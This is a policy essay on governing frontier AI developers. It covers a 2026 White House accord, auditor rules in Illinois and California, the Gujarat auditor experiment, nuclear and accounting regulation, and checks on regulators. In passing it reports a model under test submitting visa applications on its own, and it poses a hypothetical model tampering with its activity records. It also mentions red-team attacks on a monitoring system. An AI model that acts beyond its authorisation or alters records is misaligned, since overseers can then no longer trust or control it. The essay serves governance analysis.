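Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. In June he had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a move in the other direction, towards what Trump called "self-policing".

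The administration reasons that companies know their own technology best and should take responsibility for it, and that light rules will keep the United States ahead. The accord also leaves room for tougher measures, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

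The accord's main weakness is that companies can choose how they are checked. It sets up no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and the auditors report to the company's own board. A company could therefore keep its promise even if it hired a lenient auditor.

A government task force is following up on the accord. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC, the consumer-protection agency, lead it. A State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said the task force took its first action after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications.

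On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the controls in place, and aim for the board committee to have met to review compliance |

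Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as still nonbinding, but deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. If the companies meet them, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires any.

The accord gave the industry roughly what it would have chosen, but that doesn't prove capture, since Trump had opposed stricter rules all along. A more specific concern is that the task force must both keep the United States ahead in AI and report on the risks. One of its heads also runs the FTC, which is investigating two of the companies that signed. If the FTC found serious misconduct, he would have to embarrass his partners in the accord.

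### What nuclear power suggests about strict regulation

The United States has had one agency both promote and regulate a dangerous technology before, when the Atomic Energy Commission took on both roles for civilian nuclear power in 1954. Critics accused it of putting promotion first, and in 1974 Congress gave its safety work to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Many people now accuse that agency of the opposite mistake, saying its rules made nuclear power so expensive that they did more harm than good.

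American rules require nuclear operators to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". The engineer Jack Devanney argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that this standard has no stopping point, because whenever nuclear power gets cheaper, regulators can call another precaution affordable. Utilities then burn coal instead, which is far more dangerous. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, compared with about 0.03 for nuclear power, including the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

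Japan's experience supports part of the argument. Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people heated their homes less as a result, and that this caused at least 1,280 additional deaths in cold weather by 2014. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, though the evacuation killed many more people. Few people would have connected a death at home in winter with the decision to shut down the reactors.

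It is less clear that regulation explains why American reactors became so expensive. Jessica Lovering and two colleagues found in 2016 that costs rose much less in many other countries and fell in some, including South Korea. This suggests that the cause was specific to the United States, and regulation is an obvious candidate. Jonathan Koomey and two other researchers replied that the study used selective data and masked the true costs of construction.

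In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues traced over half of the increase in costs from 1976 to 1987 to expenses outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of this. Some supervision was a response to regulation, so regulation contributed to the increase, but poor management and low productivity evidently did too. Strict rules may also be one reason why nuclear power has killed so few people.

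If the critics of nuclear regulation are right, an AI regulator should count the harm caused by delay. Suppose a medical model would save 1,000 lives a year, and licensing delays it by six months, so 500 people die whom it would have saved. If the disaster that the regulator fears would kill 100,000 people, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of that disaster by more than half a percentage point. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so a cautious regulator and a careless one could both claim that their calculation was correct.

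This is an argument against heavy licensing, and it is much weaker against the current American laws. Publishing a framework and reporting incidents cost a large developer very little and don't delay a release. The comparison also assumes that the harm from an accident is limited. A reactor accident damages one region, but thieves could copy a stolen model anywhere, and no regulator could recall it.

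The timing of the nuclear rules may be more relevant to AI. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators imposed new requirements on dozens of reactors already under construction. Owners had to redesign and rebuild parts of them while paying interest on their loans. AI developers could face the same problem if governments wait for a disaster and then write strict rules in a hurry.

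## Ways to keep overseers competent and independent

Overseers depend for information, and often for money, on the industry they check. Asking them to be honest anyway has a poor record, so most reforms try to change what overseers gain by being lenient. The best evidence that this can work comes from pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no audit firm could keep the same client for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But each factory chose its own auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), often less than it cost to take and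 analyse the samples, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
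2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 percent of the measurements.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some factories under the old system. At those factories, 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, many by a suspiciously small margin. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better firms.

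About six months after the last audits, emissions from factories under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower, a modest drop compared with the normal variation between readings. The dirtiest factories cut the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. It had used such penalties in the year before the experiment, when it cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten. Honest audits might have changed little if the regulator had been unable or unwilling to act on them.

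Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory can bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeats the measurements, and repeating them achieves less if auditors can still win clients through a reputation for leniency. The experiment also lasted only two years, which may have been too short for factories and auditors to find ways around the changes.

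### Who chooses and pays the AI auditors

Under the final text of SB 315, published by the Illinois General Assembly, a large developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the same arrangement that caused the trouble in Gujarat. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the developer.

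The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on company premises and forbid note-taking. The developer then publishes a redacted report, and the state also sees only a redacted version. A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

The audit also covers only the part of the Act on safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk summaries. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours is in another part, so an auditor doesn't have to check directly whether a developer has kept an incident from the state.

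Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers hold a trial audit before the law requires one. This is a sensible way to find problems early, but it would also let a developer learn which auditors are easy to satisfy. Developers have reason to prefer lenient auditors, because critical audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, according to the law firm Cooley's guide, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

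California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for recognising expert auditors, called "independent verification organisations". The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the assessed company pay them at market rates and makes an audit relevant but not conclusive in a later lawsuit over harm. An earlier version, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The legislature dropped the commission, so the law now focuses more on certifying auditors than on setting the standards they apply.

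The other law, AB 1405, bans unregistered people from January 2029 from auditing AI systems for compliance with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the final text. Auditors may not check their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who worked for the company in the past year and had a major role in the audited activity. Their reports must state what they couldn't see. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

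Earlier versions of the rule would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final version bars them only during the audit. An auditor can therefore join the company immediately after giving it a favourable report.

| | Gujarat's new system | Illinois SB 315 | California's auditor laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | Random draw | The developer | The company, if it wants an audit |
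| Who pays? | A central pool | The developer | Usually the company |
| Who rechecks the work? | Independent engineers, for 20 percent of readings | Nobody routinely | The state, if it investigates a complaint |
| Does accuracy raise the fee? | Yes, in the second year | No | No |

California's register resembles the certificates that didn't stop false reports in Gujarat before the experiment. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, at least eight times what the governor proposed to spend on SB 53 at the Office of Emergency Services. That money might do more good paying a second team to repeat some audits.

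Illinois could adopt most of the Gujarat system. Its agency already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the law, so it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors. Rechecking an AI audit would be harder than rechecking a measurement of chimney smoke, because two auditors may honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. But a second team could rerun a sample of tests or check that the first team had read the records it cited. Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors, and there may be only a few for frontier models.

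### What an audit can establish

A company can advertise a quick check of one model as "independently audited", and most readers won't know how little that covers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels to show how thorough an audit is. They run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a particular system, to AAL-4, continuous checks that could rule out serious deception by the company.

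The paper recommends AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. For the leading developers, it recommends AAL-2 in the near term. This means more access to confidential information, less reliance on what the company says, and a review of the whole organisation, including internal use of models, security and how managers make safety decisions. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible.

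If Larkfield, the invented developer, hid a second version of its model from auditors, even a good AAL-2 audit might miss it. If the report gave the audit's level, a hospital would at least know not to treat the audit as proof that no such version exists. The paper also recommends that findings expire when their assumptions stop being true, since an update can make an audit misleading within days.

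To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction, and standard contract terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the client. Several contributors work at organisations that test or audit AI, which would gain business from these proposals. But the waiting periods and payment reforms would also restrict those organisations, so self-interest doesn't explain all the proposals.

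### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised something closer to permanent inspection. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators from outside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. It is unclear how far either company has got. Both also promised under the White House accord to hire an outside auditor, but an auditor who visits once a year would satisfy that promise.

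An embedded evaluator could see models months before release and notice when staff skip a test. METR's three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's monitoring system show that even a short stay can be useful.

Regulators in other industries have long stationed staff inside the companies they oversee. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s and normally limits them to seven years at one site. Bank supervisors have also worked inside large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who were too deferential to the banks, and one person he interviewed reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

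An evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI stays because the company allows it, whereas a nuclear inspector works for the government and can't be sent home by the plant. The companies' pledges on outside evaluation would be much stronger if the companies published their contracts with evaluators, let someone else pay and rotate the evaluators, and gave evaluators the right to tell a regulator what they found. A company that dismisses an evaluator should also have to explain why publicly.

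### Private regulators that compete

A government could go further and let private bodies write the detailed rules. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The system would work as follows:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve that result.
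3. Every developer has to buy the services of one of them and obey its rules, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the results and takes away the licence of a private regulator that falls short.

Private regulators could be more competent than a state agency because they could pay salaries that the agency can't, and they would have a reason to invent cheaper and better tests. Dean Ball's plan for private governance is similar but voluntary, and developers who join would be protected from some lawsuits. California's SB 813 grew out of the same idea, though the final version doesn't offer that protection.

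The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies have been tempted to be lenient for decades, because the companies they rate usually pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Günter Strobl and Han Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

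Suppose a private regulator could win Larkfield as a client by promising an easy review, for a profit of $20 million. If caught by the government, the regulator would lose a licence worth $100 million in future profits. Leniency would be profitable on average unless the chance of being caught was above 20 percent. If the government rechecks one approval in five and recognises a bad one half the time, that chance is only 10 percent. To deter leniency, the government would have to recheck more than two approvals in five. With only a handful of frontier developers, it could recheck every approval, but it would then need much of the expertise it had hoped to leave to the market.

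Shipping shows another way to discourage leniency. Shipowners choose and pay the private societies that certify their vessels, but port inspectors in Europe and Canada check ships independently, and their organisation publishes how each society's ships perform. If a society's ships fail too often, its reputation suffers and ports inspect its ships more often. Catastrophes are too rare for AI regulators to copy this exactly, but they could publish how often outsiders broke the safeguards that each private regulator had approved.

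### What accounting changed after Enron

Companies pay the firms that audit their accounts. This is the same conflict of interest that worries AI reformers, and financial auditors have dealt with it for a century longer. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts.

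Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services that auditors can sell to their clients and creating a separate Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Congress didn't require companies to change auditors regularly, and companies still pay their own auditors. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) tested whether the inspections helped by studying foreign companies listed in the United States, because some countries refused to admit the American inspectors. Auditors whom the inspectors could reach were more likely to report weak financial controls and doubts about a client's survival. The result suggests that inspecting auditors improves their work even if clients still pay them, though countries that shut out inspectors may differ in other ways.

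Accountants also have a common set of rules to audit against, which AI auditors lack. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has the legal power to write these rules but relies on a private body of experts, the Financial Accounting Standards Board. Since 2002, most of the board's funding has come from compulsory fees on listed companies, so no company can threaten to withdraw its donation.

Secure funding didn't protect the standards from political pressure. In the early 1990s the board planned to make companies count employees' stock options as an expense, which would have lowered the reported profits of many technology firms. Companies lobbied against the plan, the Senate voted 88 to 9 in 1994 for a resolution opposing it, and the board gave way. It imposed the rule ten years later, after the Enron scandal had weakened political opposition.

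AI auditors today mostly check developers against frameworks that the developers wrote themselves. SB 813 takes a small step towards shared standards by requiring working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Drafting standards requires their knowledge, but it also lets them decide what developers don't have to measure.

### Penalties that rise with non-cooperation

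Companies will learn to hide their mistakes from a regulator that punishes every one severely, and they won't bother to avoid mistakes if it always forgives them. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with persuasion and get tougher only if the company refuses to cooperate. They drew the penalties as a pyramid because an agency should often use the mild ones at the bottom and rarely need the severe ones at the top.

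If Larkfield reported late that a model had tampered with its activity records, an official would first ask for an explanation and a plan. If Larkfield ignored the request, it would get a formal warning, then a fine, then a court order to stop using the model, and finally lose its right to train frontier models. If it began to cooperate, the official would return to milder measures. A company is more likely to answer the first request if it believes it could eventually lose the right to train.

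This approach partly solves the problem of companies that avoid looking for bad news, because honest reporting keeps them at the bottom of the pyramid, where officials rely on persuasion. The Australian tax office adopted a version of it in the late 1990s. Its weakness is that officials have to tell cooperative companies from merely polite ones. This takes skill and leaves room for favouritism, since a friendly official can keep persuading a company indefinitely instead of penalising it.

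The American AI laws include only the milder penalties in the enforcement pyramid. Once Illinois has imposed its maximum fine, it has no stronger penalty left under the Act. The European Commission comes closer to the full range, because it can also take a model off the market. But that power is useful only if companies believe the Commission would use it on a model that thousands of European businesses depend on.

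### Letting public-interest groups watch the regulator

Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed a way to detect when a regulator has become too friendly with a company. They would give a public-interest group the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the company, and the same right to sue or prosecute under the law. An official who ignored a violation would then risk having the group expose it and take the company to court. To avoid enforcement, a company would have to capture both the regulator and the group. Groups should also be able to compete for the role, so that a complacent one could be replaced.

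American environmental law includes part of this scheme. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, citizens affected by pollution can sue the polluter if the government hasn't acted. They must provide 60 days' notice first, which gives the polluter time to comply and the agency time to bring its own case. The three state AI laws take the opposite approach. The Illinois Act, for example, creates no private right to sue and exempts incident reports from public-records requests.

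There are good reasons not to copy the environmental model completely. A report on a rogue model may contain instructions for an attack, and every extra reader makes a leak more likely. A group may sue to raise money or settle for a payment to its own projects. Developers also fund some of the organisations that work on AI policy, so those organisations may not be independent. A state could start with two or three groups that disclose their donors. It could show the unredacted reports to a few cleared members and let them object publicly without revealing secret details. It could also limit the right to sue to cases where the attorney general has declined to act.

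### Checks on the regulator itself

Several agencies are harder to capture than one. American state banks provide unusually good evidence, because federal and state supervisors take turns examining many of them on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues reported in 2014 that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Overlap therefore exposes a lenient agency. It also takes up companies' time and can lead each agency to assume that another is watching. Illinois has tried to limit the duplication by letting developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of its own rules, provided that standard also requires independent audits.

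Courts are the main protection against a regulator that punishes its critics, as Anthropic argued in its dispute with the Pentagon. But agencies that expect a lawsuit write longer justifications and act more slowly. The Government Accountability Office (2012) found that the US workplace-safety agency took more than seven years on average to issue a standard between 1981 and 2010, and gave the courts' demand for evidence as one of several causes. That is slow for frontier AI, since neither ChatGPT nor any frontier AI law existed seven years ago. Judges could let urgent safety orders take effect at once and review them within weeks.

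Outsiders can spot favouritism only if they can compare how an agency treats different companies. A useful record would list each complaint, the company, the agency's decision and its reasons, including decisions to do nothing. Illinois will publish a list of registered developers and, from 2029, a yearly report on incidents with the names removed. Removing the names protects companies that report honestly, but it also prevents the public from seeing whether the state was lenient with a governor's ally. Publishing names after a year or two might be a fair compromise. A public record could still tempt officials to bring many easy cases to improve their numbers.

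When experts are scarce, conflict-of-interest rules make it harder to fill oversight jobs. If California barred its officials from working for a developer for two years after leaving their posts, it would remove one temptation to go easy on developers, but it would probably lose some of its best applicants. Paying people during the waiting period would help, as would a narrower rule that keeps an official off any case involving a recent or likely future employer.

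A fixed review date forces legislators to check whether a law, including its computing threshold, still makes sense. Letting the law expire automatically is riskier. The American programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023 because Congress failed to renew it, and inspectors lost their authority although nobody had shown that the danger was gone. A frontier AI law would be safer if it stayed in force during the review, because a company that wanted to end it would have to win a vote instead of just delaying one.
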